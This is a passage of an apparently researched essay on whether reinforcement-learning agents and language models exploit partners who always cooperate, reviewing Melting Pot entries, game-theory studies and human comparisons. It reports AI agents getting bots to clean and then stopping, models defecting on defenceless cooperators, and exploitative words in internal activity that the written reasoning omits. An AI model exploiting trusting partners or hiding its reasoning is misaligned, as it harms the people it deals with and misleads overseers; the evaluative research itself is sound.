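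In the next stage, two agents trained together beside seven idle players. To teach them to fight and defend themselves, the team now rewarded them for shooting others and penalised them for using their beams and for being shot. Tess-v1 did something similar from the start. Three of its four training worlds contained a single active agent among idle players, and the reward was 1 for removing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. Training like this encourages agents to shoot idle players, but Trivedi and colleagues don't report how often either team's agents did so, so the size of the effect is unknown.

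These entries also weaken the assumption behind the test that the focal agent has never met anything like the bots. Both teams trained their agents beside idle players, and the contest then tested them in a game whose practice scenarios included inert bots. If such an agent took over the whole map, it would be using what its trainers had taught it, whereas a 2022 baseline in the same position had to find out during the episode that the other players would not move.

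Tess-v1 also shows that an agent's behavior in one game may reveal little about its behavior in another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same team gave its agents a reward of 1 for each green resource, -1 for each red one, and 30 for a cooperative interaction. These rewards should produce an agent that treats cooperators well, while the rewards in Territory should produce one that shoots inactive players. The team had no general view about passive players and chose whatever rewards seemed likely to raise the score in each game.

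### Getting the bots to clean

Trivedi and colleagues describe one submission in Clean Up that manipulated its partners more subtly. The bots were reciprocators, which would clean the river once a focal agent had started. The focal agents first formed a line so they could recognise one another. They cleaned long enough to get the bots to join in, then only ate apples.

The organisers don't name the team, but the winner's rules would produce much the same sequence. Its agents line up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two closest to the water become cleaners. A cleaner leaves to eat when it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or when it has seen enough other players in the water during that time (two for one cleaner, three for the other). If it then sees no apples for three steps while on the grass, it goes back to cleaning.

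The agents do less work when they see others doing it, which is more selective than anything the designers reported about the 2022 baselines. These bots would not have started cleaning on their own, so the agents were not exploiting passive bots. The organisers say the outcome was not necessarily antisocial. However, the bots did most of the cleaning, because the focal agents got them to start by helping and then stopped.

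With the four altruists, the same rules should produce the behavior the scenario's designers hoped for. The cleaners would see other players in the water and leave to eat. The monkey_king rules are less flexible because, with three focal agents, they permanently assign one to cleaning. Beside the altruists, that agent would keep cleaning unnecessarily, and the team would score lower. Someone reading the scores might mistake this for generosity, but the agent would only be following a rule that doesn't depend on who else is cleaning.

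## Results for language-model agents

Unlike Melting Pot's agents, many language models write out their reasoning before they choose a move, so researchers can check whether a model detected that its partner never retaliates. Das and Dube did this sentence by sentence with Chaipat Tirapongprasert, who ran the experiments.

Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, played 250 of the 30-round games described earlier, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. The opponents were the unconditional cooperator, the one-strike grim reciprocator, the tit-for-tat player, one that always defected and one that chose at random. The payoffs were the same as in Melting Pot 2.0, so defecting against a cooperator earned 5 and joint cooperation earned 3.

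The prompt had the model choose the action that "best serves your long-run interest", which is a selfish objective but doesn't mention points. It also gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, although every game lasted 30 rounds. At those odds a game would last a little over three rounds on average, which makes retaliation look much less harmful than it was. By the reasoning used earlier for 50-round games, a self-interested player who believed the prompt should defect from the start if it put the chance that its partner was an unconditional cooperator, rather than a grim reciprocator, above about 29%.

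### How the model recognised a cooperator

The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence to ask two multiple-choice questions, first which of the five types it was facing and then what its next move would be.

Before any reasoning, the model identified the unconditional cooperator in only 1.7% of rounds, far below the 20% expected from guessing. After a full round of reasoning, it did so in 87.8% of rounds. Over the course of that reasoning, its average probability of defecting rose from 0.27 to 0.83.

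The order of events suggests that recognizing the cooperator contributed to this rise. In games against the cooperator, the model's answer about its partner typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, while its choice of move settled at the end. Changes in the answer about the partner also predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. In early rounds where the model misidentified the cooperator, its probability of defecting was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

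Das and Dube also removed individual sentences and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the text that followed. In the round they examine most closely, removing a sentence about the partner's consistent cooperation affected the later sentences in which the model decided what type of partner it was facing. This is better evidence than timing alone that the written reasoning contributed to the decision, though the multiple-choice question may have suggested types that the model wouldn't otherwise have considered.

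### What the model gained and its partner lost

In the one game against the cooperator that the researchers show in full, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. The payoffs give these totals:

| | Model | Partner | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As played | 7 × 3 + 23 × 5 = 136 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 157 |
| If the model had always cooperated | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| If the model had always defected | 150 | 0 | 150 |

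Compared with constant cooperation, the model gained 46 and its partner lost 69. The model seems to have defected slightly less than usual in this game. An average defection probability of 0.83 corresponds to about 25 defections in 30 rounds, in which case the model would gain 50 and its partner would lose 75.

Both players cooperated for the first seven rounds, but this could not have shown the model that it was safe to defect, because a grim reciprocator would also have cooperated until the model defected. The model first defected in round 8 and could not see whether its partner would retaliate until after round 9. It therefore made its first two defections without knowing how the partner would react, but had good evidence that the partner would tolerate the other 21.

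Excluding the opening round, the model's taking rate in this game was 23 out of 29, or 0.79. It first took in the seventh of those 29 rounds, then took in all 22 that followed.

### Misreading tit-for-tat

The model was almost as willing to defect on partners who retaliated, at least at the start:

| Opponent | Average probability of defecting, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.60 | 0.98 |
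| Grim reciprocator | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.93 |

These figures include defections in reply to a partner's defection, so they aren't taking rates. By the last ten rounds, most grim reciprocators had presumably been defecting for some time, and the model's best reply was to defect back. The similar rates of 0.98 against the cooperator and 0.93 against the grim reciprocator therefore describe very different behaviour, since only the cooperator could still be exploited.

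Cooperating was the best strategy against tit-for-tat. Given the odds in the prompt, constant cooperation would earn an average of 10 points and constant defection about 7.3. The model tended to cooperate when it correctly identified this partner, but it did so in only about half of the rounds, and reasoning hardly improved its identification. Its probability of cooperating fell from 0.71 to 0.35 during the reasoning.

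In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended by misidentifying a tit-for-tat co-player, it had identified the co-player correctly earlier in the same text. In one round, it was almost certain that it was facing tit-for-tat until sentence 67, when it went back to discussing one of its own earlier defections. By sentence 75, it had dropped the correct answer. The ten-round memory also made identification harder because it left out how a long run of mutual defection had begun.

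Recognising a defenceless partner therefore explains only part of the model's behaviour. The model also tended to favour defection when it was uncertain. It identified the random opponent in only 26% of rounds but still gave defection a probability of 0.87. An agent with this tendency would gain a good deal at the expense of unconditional cooperators even if it never identified them.

Das and Dube also looked for words that the model's internal activity was close to producing, whether or not the model wrote them. Words related to exploitation appeared in 22.7% of the segments they examined in games with the cooperator, compared with 13.9% in games with the constant defector. In about three quarters of the rounds where such words appeared internally, the written reasoning contained none of them. However, in the tit-for-tat game they discuss, the concern was that the partner would exploit the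 model, so counting these words can't establish that the model intended to exploit anyone.

### Nine models and a partner who always cooperates

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test using a set of games they built, called MoralSim. Nine models played repeated games with an opponent that always cooperated and with one that always defected. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players pay into a pool that is increased and then shared equally, so each player earns the most by paying nothing.

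The summary results average over the two opponents, but it is possible to separate them approximately. Let c be a model's cooperation rate with the cooperator and d its rate with the defector. The researchers' morality score is the average cooperation rate, (c + d) / 2. They also report how often the model's move matches its opponent's previous move. Matching means cooperating with the cooperator and defecting on the defector, so this second score is about (c + 1 − d) / 2. Therefore

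c ≈ morality score + matching score − 0.5

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the neutral version, this gives 0.340 + 0.764 − 0.5, or about 0.60, so the model defected against the cooperator about 40% of the time. The estimates below are rounded to the nearest 5% because the matching score leaves out the first round. They cover both games and count money withheld from the pool as defection.

| Model | Defects on cooperator, neutral wording | Defects on defector, neutral wording | Defects on cooperator, moral wording |
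|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 65% | 95% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 95% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 90% | 20% |

Under neutral wording, eight of the nine models defected against an unconditional cooperator more than half the time. Qwen3 and the two DeepSeek models defected against almost everyone, so their results don't show that they singled out a vulnerable partner. Five others, from Gemini down to Claude except for GPT-4o mini, treated the cooperator clearly better than the defector. These five were reciprocating to some extent, whereas a purely self-interested player would have defected against both.

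Neither of these opponents responds to the model, so the table can't show whether a threat of retaliation restrains it. Backmann and colleagues also had four of the models play one another, in a scenario about whether to make a household cleaner by an environmentally harmful process. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, Claude and GPT-4o remained relatively cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama cooperated little with any opponent. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour looks more like a habit of defecting than a search for easy targets. But a language model is a poor substitute for an opponent scripted to reciprocate, because we can't be sure how it will respond to being cheated.

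*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) found that results can also vary widely between games with the same model. Mixtral 8x7B played 250 games of up to 50 rounds against opponents that defected at random with different probabilities. Against opponents that never defected, the model defected in more than 60% of rounds in some games and almost never in others. The prompt was identical, and the only source of variation was slight randomness in how the model chose its words. A single game against an unconditional cooperator, such as the 30-round example above, is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual behaviour.

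Not all older models exploited such partners either. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative in experiments by Fontana and colleagues, except when its opponent always cooperated.

### The tournaments without an unconditional cooperator

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes Google's Gemini models as ruthless players that exploited cooperative opponents. But none of the study's ten scripted opponents cooperated unconditionally. Most responded to the model's moves. The other two, one that alternated between moves and one that chose at random, defected about half the time.

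Their prompt told each model to maximise its total score and gave the probability that the match would end after each round. The cooperation rates of the two newer models were:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, a player who defects against a grim reciprocator gains 2 points immediately and loses only about 0.7 later on average. Defecting was therefore the selfish choice against both responsive and passive partners, and Gemini did so almost every time. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost unconditionally in that tournament. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16 while GPT-4o mini died out. But most matches ended after a single round, so Gemini had little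 chance to learn which opponents would tolerate defection.

In matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini scored lower when it tested a grim reciprocator, which responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. Gemini cooperated in about 70% of its moves against this partner and earned an average of 21.9 points a match, compared with 79% and 37.7 points against a strategy that repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one. An agent that exploited only defenceless partners would not have defected against the grim reciprocator, although it could not have recognised this partner before defecting.

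Gemini cooperated more when its opponents were mainly other language models, doing so in 92.5% of its moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as Gemini recognising more capable partners and adapting to them. A simpler explanation is that the other language models cooperated about 96% of the time, so Gemini had fewer defections to respond to.

### Recipients who can and cannot refuse

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept their share. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse, and then both get nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that researchers consider the dictator game a pure measure of prosociality because the recipient cannot respond to an unfair split. Comparing what a model gives in the two games therefore helps estimate how much of its generosity depends on the recipient's power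 to refuse.

Affonso's comparison of models, which extends to Claude Opus 4.6, included the dictator game and the ultimatum game, each with 100 tokens to divide. A purely selfish dictator keeps all 100. In the ultimatum game, the standard selfish solution is to offer 1, assuming the recipient will prefer one token to none. A selfish player who expects people to reject insulting offers should offer much more. For example, if recipients always accept 40 but accept 10 only half the time, offering 40 earns the proposer 60, while offering 10 earns an average of 45. A generous ultimatum offer may therefore reflect caution, which makes it weaker evidence of kindness than a generous gift in the dictator game.

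The dictator and ultimatum prompts should differ only in whether the other player can refuse. In the dictator prompt of *BehaviorBench* (2026), the other player "simply receives your choice", while the ultimatum prompt introduces a "two-player game" and names the roles of proposer and responder. Those labels, as well as the threat of rejection, might affect how much a model offers.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses shorter prompts that match more closely, and adds a variation of the dictator game that can separate a concern for equality from a memorised answer. Every dollar that the model gives up becomes four for the recipient. The selfish choice is still to give nothing. A model that equalises outcomes should give up $20, which leaves both players with $80, while one that repeats the familiar fifty-fifty split would keep $50 and give the recipient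 $200.

The same prompts have models in the recipient's role state the smallest offer they would accept. If a model would accept $1 but offers $50, the reason is evidently not that it expects its partner to behave as it would. It may still expect people to hold out for more than it would.

A model that gives little in the dictator game is failing to share, which differs somewhat from exploiting an unconditional cooperator because the recipient hasn't contributed anything. The case is different again when a model divides money on a user's behalf, since its generosity then comes at the user's expense.

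### How much depends on the prompt

In MoralSim's neutral results, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 exploited a cooperator nearly every time without being told to maximise points or given any other goal. The payoffs alone may suggest a goal, though, and measuring how much the instruction adds would require testing the same model with and without it. Payne and Alloui-Cros told every model to maximise its score, and Das and Dube always asked about long-run interest, so the effect of the instruction can't be separated from that of the model in either study.

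Moral wording has a much clearer effect. Backmann and colleagues recast the games as stories in which defecting meant misreporting earnings to a business partner, violating users' privacy or polluting the environment, and every model cooperated more. By the estimates above, GPT-4o's defection rate against the cooperator fell from about 65% to 25%, but Qwen3's fell only from 100% to 85%.

This cannot be attributed entirely to greater concern for a defenceless partner, because defecting in the privacy and pollution stories also harms the public, and the models became more willing to cooperate even with constant defectors. GPT-4o's defection rate against constant defectors fell from about 95% to 40%. The contract story is more relevant to exploitation because defecting harms only the business partner. Most models cooperated more in that story than in the other two, but some of the difference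 could be because the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the others.

The researchers then added a threat of elimination for any player whose payoff fell too low, and all the models cooperated less. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the cooperation rate by an average of only 1.8 percentage points in the configurations they checked with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

A reminder about the future can make a model more cooperative without any appeal to morality. Jung and colleagues tested models against partners that responded to the models' moves either generously or extortionately, and added a sentence saying that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B cooperated with generous partners 53 percentage points more often than with extortionate ones without this reminder, and 80 points more often with it. The reminder did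 not help the instruction-tuned model they compared it with, which was trained to follow requests but not to produce long reasoning. Such a reminder gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate with partners who retaliate, but not with an unconditional cooperator, who will cooperate in every later round anyway.

Jung and colleagues also found that reasoning models playing anonymous, single-round games sometimes defected more often against partners with the highest reputation score, +5, than against those with +4. The researchers suggest that the models may exploit very trustworthy partners when nobody will know. The effect was small, and chance could easily explain it, because the 1,000 trials were split across eleven scores and two conditions, leaving about 45 for each combination.

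Giving a model a character or an attitude can change its behaviour. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies, which the researchers turned into programs that played 1,000-round matches. Under the basic prompt, strategies written to be aggressive cooperated with strategies written to be cooperative only 26% of the time when GPT-4o wrote them and 15% when Claude did. The cooperative strategies mostly retaliated, so aggression was less successful than cooperation. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored 2.09 points a round against cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies playing each other scored 3.00 each.

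When the prompt asked for neither attitude, the models generally wrote strategies that began by cooperating and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. A strict tit-for-tat player never defects on an unconditional cooperator, so these models might not exploit such a partner when they commit to a plan in advance, even if they would when choosing one move at a time. Nobody has shown this difference within a single model, but the comparison would be easy to make. The subject of the story also mattered. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academics sharing their findings, but stopped refusing when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

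In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), four small models played as 20 characters, such as a generous man of 50 and a charming but profit-focused man of 28. The models talked with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini before each of 15 rounds. Both players shared in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The characters the researchers classed as analytical were the most likely to exploit the partner, but there were only two, and one was a risk-taker. The partner could also steal, so sharing with it may have been prudent.

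None of these experiments directly tests how a model behaves when told that its partner is a program. Das and Dube mention a "fixed opponent", which hints at a program, while the opponent in MoralSim's privacy story is Kate, a competitor developing a similar language model. The difference could matter because taking points from a script arguably harms nobody. A researcher could test this by describing the same unconditional cooperator as a person in one condition and as a short program in the other, leaving everything else unchanged.

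### Training and newer models

The effect of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples or rewards, is much less clear than the effect of prompts. Backmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which moral training encouraged cooperation but sometimes made models easier for selfish partners to exploit. Those findings concern whether others exploit the trained model. To learn whether training makes a model less likely to exploit others, researchers would have to test the same model before and after training against both a co-player that always cooperates and one that reciprocates.

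In Jung and colleagues' comparison, reasoning models adjusted more to their partners on average than instruction-tuned models did. The two groups came from different model families, so the difference may not be due to reasoning training. Das and Dube tested a model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 but did not test the model it started from, so their results don't show what that training changed.

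Chojnacki changed a model's behaviour without retraining it, by strengthening or weakening particular patterns in its internal activity. In Gemma-2B, strengthening a pattern associated with sacrifice lowered the average probability of defecting to 22%, and pushing in the opposite direction raised it to 69%. These averages cover all 64 possible histories of a three-round game, and the partner defects in most of them. The method affects cooperation in general, but the averages don't show how much it protects a partner who has never defected.

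Written lessons from earlier games can also affect later play. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.1 summarised a series of short games that rewarded defection, and the researchers added its advice to the prompts for a longer game. The players then earned 27.4% less than players with no such history. In 62% of the reasoning texts that the researchers classified, the model carried over a pessimistic view of other players, compared with under 5% when the advice was bland. A model with that history might defect on an unconditional cooperator because it expects betrayal, and someone who saw only its score could mistake this for deliberate exploitation.

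Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. The model in the sentence-by-sentence study dates from early 2025, and those in MoralSim are from the same period or older. Affonso's comparison is more recent, but its main measure of unprovoked defection combines different kinds of opponents. None of these experiments included the frontier models released since spring 2026, and no large reasoning model from 2026 has been tested in a matched comparison between an unconditional cooperator and a grim reciprocator.

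## What exploitation shows about an agent's dispositions

Two agents can take from a passive bot equally often for different reasons, and may then behave very differently with another partner or in another game. At least five explanations are possible, and each makes predictions that an evaluator can check:

| Explanation | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a reciprocator | Where harm brings no gain |
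|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-interest | Takes at every opportunity once it is confident that the partner won't retaliate | Cooperates as long as retaliation would cost more than taking gains | Does no harm |
| Habit of defecting on everyone | Takes from the first round | Takes just as readily, and continues after retaliation | Harms any partner, if the harmful action is the one it has learned |
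| Wish to harm | Takes, and would do so for no reward | Defects more than its own reward would justify | Harms the partner, unless this costs too much |
| Misreading the situation | Takes while it is mistaken | Takes while it is mistaken, and may see retaliation as proof that it was right | May do harm by accident, but stops once it understands the game |
| Treating the partner as an object | Takes for any gain, however much the partner loses | Cooperates if that pays, much as it would avoid a hazard | Neither seeks to harm the partner nor goes out of its way to avoid it |

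An evaluator can test for misreading by correcting the mistake, for example by explaining the payoffs or showing the agent its partner's full record, and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. The correction won't always reduce exploitation. In early rounds, the language model that Das and Dube tested was unlikely to defect on the unconditional cooperator when it misidentified that partner, so correcting the mistake would probably have increased exploitation.

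A wish to harm a partner is hard to detect when the harm also changes the agent's own reward. Suppose an agent values each point its partner loses as if it had gained s points itself. If harming the partner takes 1 point from the agent and 2 from the partner, the agent will do it only when s is above 0.5, so milder spite goes undetected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator raises the agent's own reward anyway, so we can't infer s from it. The best test would be a game in which harm greatly reduces the partner's reward and leaves the agent's unchanged. In Boat Race, harming the partner lowers the agent's own reward, so the game can detect only fairly strong spite. The inert bots in Territory have no reward to lose, so play against them can't measure s.

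An agent might exploit its partner out of accurate self-interest or because it treats the partner as an object. These two explanations predict almost the same choices, and both can be true of one agent. A self-interested agent in this sense has correct beliefs about how its partner will react, and it may also know that the partner is a person who will suffer. An agent that treats its partner as an object doesn't consider whether its partner is a person or will suffer. To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator has to change who the partner is while keeping the payoffs the same.

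The object view is close to a literal description of the test for Melting Pot's agents. Leibo and colleagues define a scenario mathematically by including the background bots' fixed policies in the rules of the world. An eight-player game with seven cooperating bots then becomes a one-player game, in which the bots are formally part of the environment, like the resources on the ground. An agent trained only on its own reward also has no incentive to distinguish a co-player from the rest of the world unless doing so increases that reward.

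### Exploitation by a rule with no model of its partner

Win-stay, lose-shift is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that repeats its last move after a good result (a payoff of 3 or 5 in Melting Pot) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, also call it Pavlov and report that it did unexpectedly well in simulations of mixed populations with mutation and selection. A player following it needs to remember only its own last move and payoff, and doesn't need to know that it has a partner.

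Suppose such a player cooperates for 19 rounds of a 50-round game and then defects by accident in round 20. If its partner always cooperates, the accidental defection earns 5, which counts as a good result, so the player keeps defecting until the game ends.

If the partner is a copy of the player, the accident still earns the player 5, but the copy gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both defect in round 21, get 1 each, and switch back to cooperating in round 22. Over rounds 20 and 21, the player that made the mistake earns 6, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, while its partner earns 1 instead of 6.

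With a tit-for-tat partner, the accident starts a three-round cycle in which the player exploits its partner, then both defect, then the partner exploits the player. Each averages 2 points a round from then on.

| Partner | Player's total | Partner's total | Taking rate, without the opening round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 212 | 57 | 31 of 49, or 0.63 |
| Tit-for-tat | 122 | 117 | 11 of 29, or 0.38 |
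| Copy of itself | 150 | 145 | 2 of 48, or 0.04 |

The difference between the first and last of these taking rates is real, but it comes entirely from the payoffs. Calculating separate rates for opportunities up to the first taking and after it, as suggested earlier, doesn't remove the difference, since the later rate is 30 out of 30 with the unconditional cooperator and 1 out of 29 with the copy. An evaluator who saw only the first and last rates might conclude that the player picks on defenceless partners and respects its equals. But this example shows that exploitation requires neither intent nor hostility, and that even selective exploitation doesn't require the agent to recognise a vulnerable partner.

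An evaluator could detect such a rule by overriding one of the agent's moves. If the win-stay, lose-shift player has been exploiting an unconditional cooperator and the evaluator makes it cooperate once, the player gets a payoff of 3. Its rule treats that as a good result, so it keeps cooperating. An agent that has learned it can exploit its partner should go straight back to defecting.

The same rule can also lead a player to harm its partner while lowering its own reward. In Stag Hunt, a player that switches to hunting hare while its partner always hunts stag earns half as much as before and leaves the partner with nothing. If half the reward still counts as a good result, the player will keep hunting hare and hurt them both in every round, even though harm is not its goal.

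Exploiting unconditional cooperators may help keep cooperation stable in an evolving population. Among tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes, unconditional cooperators score as well as everyone else, so their numbers can rise by chance. Once they are common enough, players who always defect can invade. Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't have this weakness, because its players start exploiting unconditional cooperators after the first mistake, which stops those cooperators from spreading by chance.

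Another Melting Pot test, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, would miss this kind of exploitation. Leibo and colleagues include it to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?" Copies of a win-stay, lose-shift player do well together and recover from their mistakes, so the strategy would pass. An agent that deliberately exploited only passive partners would also pass, provided it recognised that its copies would retaliate.

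Win-stay, lose-shift is an example of what is possible, but it isn't evidence of how any particular trained agent works. Das and Dube's model, which tended to reach a judgment about its partner before deciding to defect, was much closer to accurate self-interest.

### How people treat cooperative and pacifist partners

Social scientists studied this question in people long before anyone built such bots. Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, studied a bargainer who adopts a pacifist strategy. Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, tested in the laboratory how far eight variables could control the violence and exploitation that a pacifist faces. Together, the eight variables accounted for more than half of the opponents' behaviour.

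The pacifist strategy worked best when the human distance between the players was small, the opponent was well informed about the pacifist's intentions, the opponent had to justify their behaviour afterwards, and a non-neutral third party was present. The strongest predictors were how the opponent saw the pacifist and the experiment's demand characteristics (cues that suggest what the experimenter expects). Exploitation depended heavily on the circumstances, which is a reason not to infer a fixed disposition from one experiment, whether with people or language models.

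Reychler also found that women were no more violent than men but reached a stalemate more often, which lowered their winnings and the pacifist's. An evaluator who looked only at winnings could mistake these stalemates for unprofitable harm.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison in *Algorithm exploitation*. They recruited participants online in the United States for games that each pair played only once, and told them whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

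In the Trust game, the first player either ends the game with 30 points each or lets the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. By then, the second player knows that the first player has cooperated and can do nothing more. In this position, 75% of participants cooperated with a person but only 34% cooperated with an AI.

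The researchers designed a game called Reciprocity to make the partner's kindness unmistakable. The AI or the other person gives up a safe payoff to let the participant make the final choice, and can't gain more by doing so than by keeping the safe payoff. The full set of cooperation rates was as follows, with the amounts at stake when a player defects on a cooperator:

| Game | Player's gain | Partner's loss | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
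|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | $0.60 | $1.40 | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | $1.00 | $1.00 | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | $0.60 | $1.40 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | $0.60 | $1.00 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | −$1.00 | $2.00 | 86% | 80% |

These results rule out several of the five explanations for the difference between the two kinds of partner. Participants didn't expect the AI to be less cooperative. Among second players in the Trust game, 83% had expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% for a person. Pure self-interest can't explain the difference either. The money was the same and neither partner could retaliate, so a purely selfish second player would have taken from both every time.

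The Stag Hunt result is evidence against a wish to harm or outdo machines. Participants who defected against a cooperative AI would finish ahead of it, but would earn $1 less than if they had cooperated. The difference between 86% and 80% was not statistically significant. However, because the partner would lose $2, the game would detect spite only in people who valued a machine's loss at more than half as much as their own gain, so the result can't rule out milder spite.

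The remaining explanation is that many participants didn't feel they owed the AI anything. In the Reciprocity game, those who exploited the AI felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a person. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not mind inequality with a machine, or may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice they should reciprocate.

The Trust result is the most convincing because the difference is large and participants remained keen to exploit the AI when the researchers repeated the game with two other descriptions of the AI. The differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are much smaller, and more people cooperated with the AI when the researchers repeated Chicken.

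In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the senior researcher, Ophelia Deroy, says that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it is "cooperative no matter what". Her prediction is reasonable, but it goes beyond the experiments, in which the AI cooperated only as often as people did. No participant faced a machine they knew would always cooperate.

The tendency to cooperate less with an AI than with a person may not hold everywhere either. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 participants in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. Second players in the Trust game cooperated 66% of the time with a person and 56% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Prisoner's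 Dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%.

Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Americans who exploited a person averaged 1.5. Guilt may have restrained the Japanese participants, but the study can't show that it did. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference between AI and human partners as small as the one it observed in Japan, so Japanese participants may exploit AI somewhat more than they exploit people too. The evidence that they exploited AI less than Americans did is stronger, at least in the Trust game.

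The payoffs and rules were practically the same in both countries. If people can differ this much in how they treat the same cooperative machine, we can't identify a player's motive from the game and the taking rate alone.

### Does it matter if the victim is a bot?

Someone could object that this is irrelevant to trained agents, because taking from a bot wrongs nobody. The seven cooperators in Melting Pot are fixed neural networks, and the points they lose are worth nothing to anyone. On this view, an agent that exploits them is no more sinister than a person who captures a chess computer's pieces.

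An agent's behaviour toward a grid-world bot could be evidence about how the agent treats others, even though hardly anyone would claim that the bot can be wronged. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* makes a similar distinction for robots that befriend the people they care for. It argues that people could wrong such a robot itself, whereas it interprets the philosopher Bartek Chomanski as concerned with the bad attitude of people who create artificial servants.

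The American results give the objection some support. Second players in the Trust game exploited 66% of the AI agents but 25% of the people, so a prediction based on how they treated AI agents would have overestimated how often they exploited people by a factor of more than two and a half. But the researchers had told these participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the participants evidently cared about the difference.

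But an agent may treat people as it treats bots if it can't tell them apart or never considers which it is dealing with. Leibo and colleagues want agents to cope with unfamiliar individuals "who may well be human", and give the example of a manufacturer whose self-driving cars must share the road with human drivers and competitors' cars.

A Melting Pot agent sees only an image of the grid and its players. If a person controlled one of those players and copied an unconditional cooperator exactly, the agent could not tell the two apart, so it would take from both at the same rate, apart from chance. But real people seldom behave like these bots. Somebody who lost points repeatedly would probably retaliate or avoid the agent, so the result with bots is most informative about people who can't do either.

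A language model can learn who its partner is. The comparison suggested earlier, describing the same partner as a person or as a program, would show whether this affects the model's behaviour. If the model takes from the program but not from the person, that supports the objection, especially if it still does so when the prompt only hints that the partner is human. If it takes equally from both, that supports the reply, and more strongly if its written reasoning never mentions what the partner is.

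Even an agent that cares about people can exploit them if it is unsure whom it has met. Suppose an agent values a person's reward as much as its own and a bot's reward at nothing. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator gains the agent 2 and costs the partner 3. If h is the probability that the partner is a person, the agent should defect whenever

2 > 3h

which means whenever h is below about 0.67. If half of all its partners were people and it couldn't tell which, this well-meaning agent would defect on every one of them. In the Trust game, where the second player gains 30 and the partner loses 70, the threshold would be about 0.43. A test in which the agent knows for certain that its partner is a program can't show how it would handle this uncertainty.

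Karpus and colleagues worry that if machines routinely pass as human, people who doubt whether a partner is human may begin to exploit real people more.

The objection is also weaker when the bot acts for somebody. A self-driving car that gives way may have a passenger who arrives late. In some of the 2021 experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and participants still exploited it in the Trust game. But an institution is not a particular person, and Karpus and colleagues cite other research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its payoff determined another person's pay. An evaluator should therefore tell a language model who, if anyone, receives the bot's points, or at least vary this between conditions.

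### Restraint from concern or from fear

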